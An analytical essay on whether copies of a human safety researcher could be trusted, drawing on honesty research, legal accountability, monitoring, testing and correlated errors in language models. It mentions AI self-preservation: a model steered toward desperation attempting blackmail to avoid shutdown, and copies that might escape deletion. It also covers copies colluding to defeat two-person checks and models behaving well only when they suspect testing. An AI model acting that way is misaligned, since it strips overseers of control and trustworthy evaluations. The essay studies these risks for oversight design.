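If the same people behave so differently when checks change, it may be a mistake to explain their conduct by character at all. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued this in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999). He thought people are far too quick to attribute behaviour to character when the situation explains it better, and he doubted that character traits, as ordinarily understood, exist. John Doris took a more moderate position in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people have stable dispositions but thought that most are narrow. Someone may always return extra change to a shopkeeper and always cheat on his taxes, so calling him "honest" or "dishonest" would mislead.

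In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child's behavior in one setting was a poor guide to their behavior in another, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.23.

Defenders of character have answered that a weak correlation between single acts is compatible with a strong one between averages. If two tests correlate at r, the average of k tests correlates with the average of another k at

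R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each group, R is about 0.73. So an observer who has seen a child take nine tests can predict fairly well how honest the child will be across the next nine, but not the result of any single test.

Gopal Sreenivasan objected instead that the children may not have seen the situations as the experimenters did. A child who keeps a coin left in a puzzle box may not think of it as stealing, so keeping it shows little about whether she steals. Rachana Kamtekar argued that virtue involves thinking well about what a situation requires, and that the critics had mistaken it for a reflex that produces the same behaviour everywhere. Many defenders add that full virtue is rare, so experiments on ordinary people can't disprove it. But if full virtue is rare, an institution that wants to copy a virtuous person will have trouble finding one, because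 most of the people it considers trustworthy won't qualify.

The diplomats' behaviour partly supports both sides. Their home countries' norms predicted how they behaved thousands of miles away with no enforcement, which is hard to explain if only the immediate situation matters. But one new rule then nearly eliminated the differences in how many tickets they left unpaid. Jensenius and Wood take the psychologist Walter Mischel's view that behaviour depends on the person and the situation together, which seems plainly right.

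The dispute over character affects how much anyone can infer about the person being copied, not whether a perfect copy is possible. If Doris is right, the fact that she is scrupulous with data when colleagues can see it is little evidence of what she would do with a password when nobody is watching. If his critics are right, a varied record supports a reasonable guess about her average conduct but only a weak one about any single decision, which is not enough for a laboratory worried about one disastrous act.

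### Why there is no single figure

Suppose the researcher does something wrong in 0.1% of her decisions with checks in place and in 1% without them. She behaves well 99% of the time even without checks, but checks prevent nine-tenths of her misconduct. Much of the disagreement about whether people are "basically honest" comes from mixing up these two measures. The second is more useful for deciding how much to worry about a copy, because it shows that removing the checks would increase the harm tenfold.

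Neither figure carries over from one case to another. Some people, including most of the Norwegian diplomats and many of the callers, barely respond to checks, while others change within a fortnight. *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of 565 studies, reports that dishonesty varies with age and gender. Higher stakes made no difference to honesty with dice but made people more honest with wallets. Conduct may also worsen the longer people go unchecked, though the evidence for this comes mainly from parking. A check that reliably leads to punishment has much more effect than one that leads to an awkward meeting.

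An institution that has to plan without its own measurements should probably assume that most carefully chosen people would behave nearly as well unchecked, at least at first, and that a minority would behave much worse. It usually can't tell beforehand who they are. A hundred different hires will almost certainly include some of each kind, whereas a hundred copies of one person will all be the same kind.

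### From parking tickets to treason

Most of these studies concern small sums and minor offences, because researchers may not tempt people to commit serious crimes. Grave offences probably depend less on checks. Almost everyone thinks of selling secrets as a matter of conscience, but few people think of illegal parking that way. The wallet results also suggest that people hold back more when an act feels more like theft. A researcher who would fudge her expenses might be horrified by the idea of sabotaging a safety test.

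But the temptations in these experiments were also small. The most anyone could gain from lying about a die or coin was $50, and the fullest wallet held less than $100. Aldrich Ames asked the KGB for more than 500 times as much as was in that wallet. The data don't show that people's reluctance to be dishonest keeps growing faster than their temptation up to sums like that, and people in serious debt may behave differently.

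Grave betrayals are so rare that studies of this size couldn't detect a large change in their rate. Suppose that removing checks raised the chance of a serious betrayal from one in 10,000 per person per year to one in 1,000. That tenfold increase could be disastrous for a laboratory with dangerous secrets. Yet among 500 people studied for a year without checks, the expected number of betrayals would be 0.5, and the most likely result would be none.

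The way people respond to checks probably does carry over. They form beliefs about whether anyone is looking, sometimes from very little evidence, and some go further after getting away with something. Ames, who went from a supposed swindle to a grave betrayal within two months, fits the pattern of the callers, though one case can't show how common that pattern is. The size of the effect carries over much less well. Enforcement cut parking violations by 98%, but that doesn't show that removing checks would make a researcher fifty times as likely to commit treason. Nor does the fact that strangers return wallets show that removing checks would make no difference.

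## Which checks would a copy lose, and what could replace them?

An employer that hires the researcher also benefits from checks on her that it didn't create, such as the criminal courts, her profession and her family. Some of these wouldn't apply to her copy. Critics have made a similar complaint about today's AI systems. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character the company wants them to have, compares Claude with experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their own judgment. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, a 2026 response from the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that professionals earn this discretion by being accountable. A professional can lose her job or her licence, and people can sue her. Claude faces nothing comparable, so they think the comparison gives it credibility it hasn't earned.

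Wimmer and colleagues' point about accountability applies to a perfect copy, although their other objection, a doubt that language models exercise judgment, doesn't, because the copy has exactly the professional's judgment. But they overstate the importance of accountability by treating it as what makes a professional trustworthy. Diplomats from Norway and Sweden left almost no parking tickets unpaid in New York, even though the city couldn't make them pay. Some people behave much worse without checks, though, so it matters which checks a copy would lose.

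### Courts and lawsuits

Criminal law restrains the researcher because she fears prison and couldn't easily reoffend from inside one. Switching off a copy prevents further offences more completely than any prison could, but deterring a copy is harder. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argued that sanctions deter robots only if their algorithms take sanctions into account. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that AI agents trained only to be loyal would break the law for their principals more freely than human henchmen, because they have no innate fear of punishment. A perfect copy is an exception because it has the researcher's fear of prison, though it has no body to imprison.

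Someone the researcher injures can sue her, but a copy owns nothing, so its victim would have to sue the company behind it. Since 1 January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred businesses from arguing in their defence that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* gives the example of Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity. Companies still have other defences, but a victim who wins may be better off than one who wins against the researcher, because a company can usually pay more than an employee.

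The company's liability gives it a reason to supervise the copy, but gives the copy a reason to behave only if the copy cares what happens to the company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this problem in *How to Count AIs* with an imagined law that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart can't detect every dangerous applicant or watch every employee all day, while the employee knows his own plans and can easily abandon them.

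Their remedy is to give AI systems something to lose. AI systems would run an "A-corp", a company with human owners that holds the money and computing power its AI managers need for their goals. A court could then take away some of that money or computing power. This might work on a copy of the researcher if it wanted to continue her research itself, but it would work less well if the copy cared only that somebody finished it.

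Punishment also has to fall on the right party. Arbel and colleagues describe identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this doesn't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both to deter either. Jailing the living researcher for her copy's crime would deter the copy only if it cared about her, and it would be unjust if she had no control over what the copy did.

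A perfect copy would keep the researcher's sense of duty to obey the law, however strong or weak it is. Lawyers hope to build this sense of duty into AI systems, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) leaves open whether researchers can. The paper argues that sanctions would fail against an AI system told to make as much money as the law allows, because it would find loopholes that nobody could detect.

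### A licence and a good name

Doctors and auditors can lose their licences. AI safety researchers don't need a licence, but they need a reputation for honesty, and proven fraud could end their careers. A copy has no career of its own to lose. Institutions could refuse to run a copy that had misbehaved, much as a profession strikes off a member, but they would have to know about the misbehaviour, and the company running the copy might prefer not to disclose it.

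If the news did get out, the living researcher would probably suffer for it. People would reason that if her copy sold secrets, she might too, and a perfect copy's behavior is indeed evidence of what she would do in the same situation. But she might never be in that situation, and she may have had no say in putting the copy there. She therefore has good reason to demand a say in how anyone uses her copy. The risk to her reputation is also a weak check on the copy, which would start out caring about her good name as much as she does.

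### Colleagues, second signatures and locked doors

Colleagues can notice that someone has changed. One of Aldrich Ames's colleagues noticed his sudden wealth, which two polygraph tests missed. A copy doesn't buy houses or come to work drunk, so its colleagues can judge it only by its work. If they miss a change, the people who rely on that work find out later, when it harms them. However, regular restarts give a copy much less opportunity to change than Ames had over 23 years.

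Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive act alone. For example, one employee requests a payment and another approves it. This protects the institution even from people who don't fear punishment. If two people would each let a bad request through 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will let through only one bad request in 10,000. The rule works equally well on a copy as long as the second signatory is a different person, not another copy of the same researcher. But a human signatory might reasonably object, because she would be the only one of the two a court could imprison.

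Limits on access also carry over well. Passwords and locked rooms restrict what the researcher can take, whatever her character, and software permissions can do the same for a copy. Limits on hours need more thought, because nobody designed the most important one, which is the researcher's need for sleep. While she sleeps, her colleagues can check what she has done. A copy can work all night unless someone sets a limit, and if nobody remembers to set one, the people who depend on its work will suffer the consequences.

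### Family

The researcher has family and friends she would hate to disgrace and can talk to when a request seems odd. They may also depend on her salary. A copy loves the same people, and might refuse a bribe because the researcher's daughter would be horrified to hear of it. But it can't go home and talk the matter over, and the daughter doesn't depend on it for income.

Anyone who threatens the daughter could pressure the copy just as effectively as the researcher. The copy is therefore still vulnerable through its love for the family, even though it has lost part of their steadying influence. The daughter bears some of that risk, and she probably wasn't consulted. The copy does have the advantage that it can't fall into debt through a divorce.

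### Letting the copy think it is the person

A copy that thinks it is the living researcher will fear prison and disgrace as much as she does, even though neither can happen to it. Her record is also a better guide to its behaviour than if it knew it was a copy, because it thinks it is in the same position she was in when she earned that record. It may therefore seem sensible not to tell the copy what it is.

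The institution would then have to deceive the copy for as long as it ran. The copy would expect to have lunch, hear back from friends and read news that fitted with yesterday's. Suppose that each hour there is a 1% chance that some inconsistency reveals the truth. The deception would last through an eight-hour day about 92% of the time, but through a 200-hour project only about 13%. Restarting the copy would erase its discovery, but someone would first have to notice that it had found out.

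Lying to the copy about what it is could be worse than being honest with it if the copy found out. It would then know that prison was no threat to it and that its employer had lied. The students who sorted coins apparently retaliated just for being distrusted, and the copy would have a much better reason for resentment.

The institution might avoid lying by leaving the copy unsure whether it is the copy or the original. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon. People who never lie send him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that the villain should now think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate,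 and so has a strong reason to surrender.

The principle behind this is that if someone knows his present state of mind occurs several times, perhaps at different dates, and can't tell the occurrences apart, he should consider each equally likely to be his own. Suppose the makers record the researcher up to nine o'clock one morning and start a copy from that moment 99 times. The moment then occurs 100 times, but only once in the life of someone who can go to prison. A copy that knows this should think there is a 1% chance that it is the living researcher. If it weighs risks in proportion to their probability, the threat of ten years in prison will count about as much as a certain five weeks.

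Other philosophers dispute the principle. Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that it confuses risk, where someone has grounds for assigning odds, with uncertainty, where they don't. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that Elga's reasoning is circular. Even if the principle is correct, it concerns what someone ought to believe, while a perfect copy believes whatever the researcher would. If she would be stubbornly certain that she was the original, the copy will be too. Clear evidence that it was a copy would also end its doubt, along with any remaining fear of prison.

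### Telling it the truth

The institution can tell the copy that it is a copy. The copy would still imitate the researcher exactly, doing whatever she would do if she received the same news and believed it. But nobody knows what she would do, because she never faced that situation in her twenty clean years.

The copy might behave better than the original. With no salary or career to protect, she would have fewer reasons to cheat, and she may care about her work for its own sake. But she might also decide that she is no longer bound by promises the original made when she had a house and a pension, or become desperate to reach her family. She would presumably still have a conscience after learning she was a copy, but she would have to apply it in circumstances nobody has lived in before.

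Perhaps the institution could ask her beforehand what she would do as a copy. Her answer would show what she expects, and a copy would be equally likely to give it, but it would be weak evidence of what she would really do. People wrongly predicted that fuller wallets would make others less honest, and Ames couldn't fully explain his own conduct even afterwards. The question is more useful for ruling people out. If a candidate says she would owe nothing to anyone as a copy, the institution should probably copy someone else.

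The copy's makers could also observe the original while she lived under the conditions the copy would face. She might spend a month alone, communicating only by typed message and relying on notes to learn what she had done the day before. This would show how well she worked and how she coped with being alone. It wouldn't show how she behaved with nothing to lose, because she would know that she was going home at the end of the month and that her reputation was still at stake.

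A better version could draw on Elga's argument. One morning, the makers could truthfully tell her that they will later start many copies of her from her state at that moment. If she took this seriously, she would think she was probably a copy, and her conduct that morning would be evidence of how she behaves when she thinks so. The evidence would cover only the first few hours, though, and she might dismiss the idea.

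The institution could learn much more by telling the copy the truth and watching what it does. The researcher's record would still be weak evidence about the copy, but the copy would begin to build its own.

### Testing it again and again

This possibility has attracted people to the idea of copying minds for years. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discussed software that imitates particular human brains. He pointed out that its owners could learn where the copies' loyalties lay by giving them exhaustive psychological tests, putting them in staged situations, and observing the software directly. He suggested running each copy for a limited time and then replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state, because experience might change its loyalties. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint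 work with Shulman, also described testing people repeatedly from the same starting point and giving them carefully chosen roles.

Repeated tests could fill the largest gap in the researcher's record: how she behaves when she is sure nobody will find out. The makers could start half the runs with convincing evidence that an auditor will see everything, and the other half with convincing evidence that nobody will. If she does something wrong in 0.1% of decisions with checks and 1% without them, about 1,100 runs of each kind would probably reveal the difference. The makers would also learn something about the living researcher that she may never have wanted anyone to know, so they should get her consent first.

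This is harder if the copy knows it is a copy. It then also knows that its makers can stage almost anything, so it may never feel sure that it is alone. That suspicion helps keep it honest, but it also makes the test results unreliable. The copy may pass a thousand tests only because it suspected it was being tested, and those results would be little help in predicting what it would do if it later found strong evidence that nobody was watching.

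As a deterrent, tests can work without any lies. The institution can truthfully tell the copy that some of its sessions are tests, without saying which. Let q be the share that are tests, G what the copy would gain from a bad act in a real session, and L what it would lose if the session turned out to be a test. Assume it can't tell the two apart. A copy that cared only about costs and benefits would expect to gain from the bad act only if

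(1 − q) × G > q × L, which means q < G / (G + L).

If the loss is four times the gain, tests deter the copy once they make up more than 20% of sessions. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, they must make up more than 80%. Most people don't calculate this coldly, but the formula shows where tests are weaker than prison, because the copy may have only the rest of the afternoon to lose, while the researcher has years of freedom.

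### Complete records

Companies that use AI systems have begun to discuss similar checks, though their reason is that they don't know what the systems will do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple equivalents for AI agents, and proposes a strategy based partly on making agents visible. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful insiders. He wrote that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes, and that an attacker can take control of it. He didn't assume that the models were malicious.

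Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, and wants companies to be able to reproduce an outcome without relying on the model's own account of it. With a perfect copy, investigators could also restart it from just before a bad decision, change one message, and see how often it still made the same choice. If the CIA had been able to do this with a copy of Ames, it could have removed his debts and counted how often the copy still went to the embassy.

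Records replace some of what colleagues and neighbours notice about a person, and in the copy's case they cover everything it reads and does. But somebody has to read and interpret them. In 1991, for example, the CIA failed to put together the information it already had on Ames. A colleague who knows the researcher well may sense that something is wrong before she can point to any evidence. Records also can't undo a leak, so for some acts they help only with the investigation.

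### Looking inside

The makers could also inspect the copy's internal workings, which no employer can do with a person. Researchers have begun doing this with existing models. Anthropic found internal patterns in Claude that correspond to states such as desperation and calm, according to Wimmer and colleagues. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down.

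A reliable reading of this kind would be far better than a polygraph. The makers could stage situations in which the copy lied, learn what lying looked like inside it, and test their instruments on cases where they already knew the truth. But a staged lie may look different from a real one, and most alarms would probably be false, as with the polygraph.

The definition of a perfect copy also covers only its behaviour, so its insides may be nothing like a brain. In that case, inspectors couldn't use knowledge of human psychology to work out what to look for. Nadella admits that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular weights or training data. He insists that companies should be able to read a model's reasoning, but also says that the reasoning it writes down isn't dependable. For now, inspection is a promising addition to the other checks, but it doesn't justify dropping any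 of them.

### The emergency brake

Nadella compares containment to an emergency brake and says an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This is a copy's clearest advantage over the researcher, because a copy that its makers have stopped can't talk to anyone, whereas a suspended researcher leaves with everything she knows and can still talk to a journalist or a spy that evening. But the brake works only on machines the institution controls, and only if somebody sees the danger in time.

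It also gives the copy a motive that the researcher never had. Shulman's scheme depended on copies that would willingly accept deletion, and he acknowledged that more self-concerned ones would prefer to escape. In a survey he cites, philosophers were split on whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. A copy of someone who thinks deletion is death might go to great lengths to avoid being deleted.

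A copy that doesn't mind being stopped is easy to stop, but the threat of being stopped won't deter it. If the copy dreads being stopped, the threat will deter it from small offences but tempt it to commit large ones to avoid being stopped. The copy that doesn't mind is probably safer for an institution that supervises it closely and has a reliable way to stop it. The institution should find out how the researcher feels about being stopped before copying her.

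### Who watches the people in charge?

Courts, professional bodies and families are mostly independent of the researcher's employer, and they restrain it as well as her. If her employer asks her to falsify a safety test, she can refuse because she fears prosecution or because her profession would disown her. The employer controls nearly all of the substitutes for these checks. It reads the records, designs the tests and can halt the copy. If it wants the test falsified, none of these will prevent the copy from agreeing, and if the copy refuses, the employer can restart it and ask again. The warning in Lawfare about AI henchmen therefore partly applies to a copy, even though the copy has inherited the researcher's conscience and fear of punishment.

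Nadella asks for independent audits, but he means independent of the model. The audits would also need to be independent of the company. He wants companies to tell those affected when a system fails and to share what went wrong with the rest of the industry. Such disclosure would restore part of the check that reputation places on people, provided companies report failures they would rather hide. Shulman warned of the same danger on a larger scale, where a state staffed by copies with fixed loyalties could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

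The copy may need protection too. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent the kind of testing she described. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss the tension between keeping AI systems safe and treating them well if they merit moral concern. A perfect copy would protest whenever the researcher would, and its makers might not know whether it could be wronged. Tempting it a thousand times, searching its thoughts and deleting it at the end of each afternoon would be monstrous if done to a person. If the makers hold back for that reason, they will know less about the copy and have less control over it.

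## What changes when every copy has the same weaknesses?

An institution can run several copies of the researcher and have them check each other. Whether the group is safer than a single copy depends on why she fails.

Paul Christiano, using himself as an example, wrote that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. If ten copies of him worked together, two would almost never feel the urge at once, so the others could outvote the one that did. But a clever argument might also persuade him to sabotage the group's work, and the same argument would then persuade all ten copies.

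The urge is a random lapse, while the argument causes a triggered failure. Christiano uses "reliability amplification" to mean combining several agents so that the group outvotes or catches random lapses. "Security amplification" means combining them into a group that is harder to manipulate than any member. Voting can improve reliability but not security, so for security he proposed splitting questions into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

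### What a vote can fix

Suppose the researcher gives the wrong answer in 1% of cases, and the institution goes with the majority of three copies. If all her errors are random lapses, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies happen to err in the same case:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

If 1% of cases cause the person to err every time, all three copies get those cases wrong, and a majority vote doesn't help. If half her errors are of this kind and half are random, the vote removes nearly all the random errors but none of the rest.

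| Cause of her errors | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random lapses | 1% | 0.03% | practically zero |
| Half of each kind | 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All triggered | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Her employer can't tell from her error rate which row she belongs in, but the copy's makers can find out by rerunning each failed case from the same starting point.

Many failures will lie somewhere in between. In these cases, a large enough vote will nearly always give the answer she reaches more than half the time, whether it is right or wrong. If a certain kind of question misleads her 30% of the time, a large vote will nearly always get it right. But if it misleads her 60% of the time, a majority of nine copies will be wrong 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

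The researcher in the earlier example gave in to 20% of skilled manipulation attempts. Suppose nine copies of her vote, and an attacker needs to win over five. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working on each copy independently, he will succeed only about 2% of the time. If instead 20% of attempts work on every copy and the rest work on none, he will still succeed 20% of the time, and more often once he learns which ones work. An employer who knows only the 20% figure can't tell whether a vote would nearly solve the problem or not help at all.

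Voting is also harder when a task has many good answers. Three copies asked to design an experiment may come up with three different sensible designs. Christiano suggested letting the copies talk first, then having each make a proposal and vote on all the proposals. But if the group adopts one copy's plan and that copy later has a lapse, the others can take over only if they understand the plan well enough to finish it.

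Having the same weaknesses can be an advantage. Suppose any one of a laboratory's hundred staff could sell its most dangerous secret, and one in a hundred potential hires would do so. If the laboratory hires a hundred different people, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a traitor. If it uses a hundred copies of one randomly chosen person, the chance is only 1%, but then all hundred are traitors. The expected number of traitors is one either way. Copies are therefore much safer for keeping a secret that a single traitor can give away, but more dangerous for work in which colleagues are supposed to stop each other, because when the original is a traitor nobody honest is left to object.

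### Averaging one person's judgments

Researchers also have to make numerical judgments, such as how likely a new system is to be dangerous. Suppose n judgments each have variance σ², and the errors in any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten judgments has 55% of the variance of a single one, and adding more judgments can't bring it below 50%.

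*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, helps explain where this floor comes from. The book distinguishes bias, the average error of a whole group of judges, from several kinds of noise. Some judges are stricter than others, some are unusually strict about particular kinds of case, and the same judge may decide differently on another day. In a court with many different judges, the strict and the lenient partly cancel out on average. If copies of one strict judge staff the whole court, nothing offsets the strictness, so a difference between judges becomes a bias of the court. Averaging can then remove only the variation from one occasion to another.

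How much this matters depends on how much people's judgments differ from each other compared with how much one person's judgments vary. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured both using nearly 1.2 million entries to competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass, and the closest guess won €100,000. Many people entered several times. Averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy, but the average of ten guesses from one person was slightly less accurate than the average of two guesses from different people.

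They also estimated that, without the effect of people learning as they went along, averaging endless guesses from one person would have been about as good as averaging the guesses of one and a half people. This implies that personal bias varied about twice as much between people as random noise did within each person. The table uses that ratio, with the variance of the noise set to one, and leaves out bias that everybody shares.

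| Number of judgments averaged | Remaining error, different people | Remaining error, copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.01 |

Several copies guessing once may vary more than one person guessing repeatedly, because she remembers her first guess and may stay close to it, while the copies can't see each other's answers. But copies that start from the same moment also share her mood and thoughts. Van Dolder and van den Assem found that two guesses from one person had a correlation of more than 0.8 when she made them at the same time and about 0.5 when she made them weeks apart. The makers could probably get a similar drop in correlation by starting copies from different days of her life. Even at a correlation of 0.5, though, the combined guesses of any number of copies would be no more accurate than those of two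 independent people.

Expertise may reduce the benefit further. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Untrained people benefited from averaging their own repeated estimates. Another group first did twelve practice rounds with the right answer given, which cut their squared error to about a fifth. They then gave almost the same answer each time, so averaging their own estimates didn't improve accuracy. Averaging across different trained people still helped a lot. Counting asterisks is very different from judging an AI system, but a laboratory would want to copy an expert, and an expert may repeat the same errors.

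### A second signature from the same person

The rule that two signatories must approve a sensitive request protects an institution much less if both are copies of the same researcher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for two checkers that works equally well here. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each signatory approves a bad request, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

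P(both approve) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two signatories each approve 1% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve about one bad request in 10,000. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, both will approve about one in 920. Two copies whose mistakes are half random and half triggered have a correlation of about 0.5, so both will approve about one in 200. The second copy then catches only about half of the bad requests the first one approved, compared with 99% if their mistakes were independent.

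Correlation matters most when both signatories are careful, because p₁p₂ is then tiny and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the correlation term. This helps explain a discouraging result from Gorbett and colleagues, who had pairs of AI models judge whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. These models made so many mistakes that they would often have erred together by chance. For two signatories who each miss 1%, the same drop in correlation would cut their joint mistakes by more than a quarter, from about 0.37% to 0.27%.

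The rule is also supposed to make conspiracy risky. An employee who wants to steal something has to approach a colleague, who might report him. A copy can guess how another copy would respond by asking itself what it would do in that position. It might guess wrong, since people predict their own conduct badly, but it knows far more about the other copy than a thief knows about a colleague. If it expects the other copy to go along with the plan, the rule no longer deters it.

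Peer review by another copy is more useful than this suggests, because reviewing a paper is different from writing one. The researcher who excluded three of her method's failures did so after a disappointing result. A copy that reads the finished paper hasn't just had that disappointment, and might ask why she never checked the successes with the same care. It would also catch slips such as a mistyped figure. But if she has never learned that a certain statistical test is unreliable on small samples, none of her copies knows it either. A report with ten favourable reviews might then look as if ten experts had approved it, although the institution has consulted only one.

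### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Nobody can measure this on perfect copies, because none exist, but researchers can ask one language model the same question many times, or ask many models, and see whether the wrong answers match. Today's models are not copies of a person, and their mistakes may have different causes.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions a model had got wrong and asked it each one 15 more times. Some wrong answers changed between attempts, much like random lapses, while others came back every time, much like triggered failures. Larger models made far fewer of the changing errors than small models did, but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more.

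Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found something similar by switching a model's step-by-step reasoning on and off while changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller of two models. Voting didn't become less useful overall, because the model also made fewer mistakes. On those maths problems, voting gained about a quarter of the accuracy available to it, with or without reasoning.

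Larger models, models that reason and trained people counting asterisks all seem to make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of the errors they still make. These are very different cases, and the pattern may not hold for professional judgment or for honesty. If it does, choosing the person to copy more carefully would reduce the share of her remaining failures that a vote among copies can remove.

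Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. More accurate models' wrong answers matched more often, even when different companies had made the models.

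Tan and colleagues' results look more encouraging. Among the questions on which one model kept repeating an error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The two results are compatible, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the larger model got right. A different checker can therefore catch many mistakes by getting the right answer itself, even if the two tend to agree when both are wrong. A copy of the person who made the mistake is much less likely to get the right answer.

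Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. The formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is one divided by the bracket in the variance formula. Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more such models could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items. The corresponding figures for human annotators, across three sets of questions, were between about 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people may be considerably more independent of each other than these models are.

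A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so a better way of choosing among the answers could in principle have recovered much of what the vote missed. With copies of one person, there would usually be much less to recover, because they would share the same gaps in knowledge.

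### Nine researchers with the same idea

People who propose copying a safety researcher usually want the copies to work on many projects at once, so it matters whether they would all do the same project. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with nine instances of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Their task was to find ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week.

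Anthropic pointed each instance in a slightly different direction, suggesting, for example, that one look at the model's internal workings and another change the weight given to different training data. Together they reached 0.97 after five more days. When Anthropic left out these suggestions, the instances quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. In the full account of the work, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and found that the instances without suggestions were soon working on only a few of them.

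Copies of a researcher would probably need similar prompting, and the experiment suggests that even vague suggestions can help a lot. But different starting points gave the instances different things to try, and they could use an automatic score to see which ones worked. When someone has to judge whether a result is convincing, giving the copies different starting points helps less, because they all share the same judgment.

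Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are concerned about this kind of judgment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new system is safe, even if none of the agents means any harm. In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each providing evidence that the next system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The danger looks small if the papers are treated as independent, but it is much greater if they all rest on the same unnoticed assumption.

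A hypothetical example shows how much a shared assumption could increase the risk. Suppose a laboratory runs ten studies on a system that it initially thinks is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe system would pass all ten, while a dangerous one would have an even chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a dangerous system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so after ten passes the laboratory should put the probability of danger at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case a dangerous system would pass every time. The probability of danger after ten passes is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies built on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

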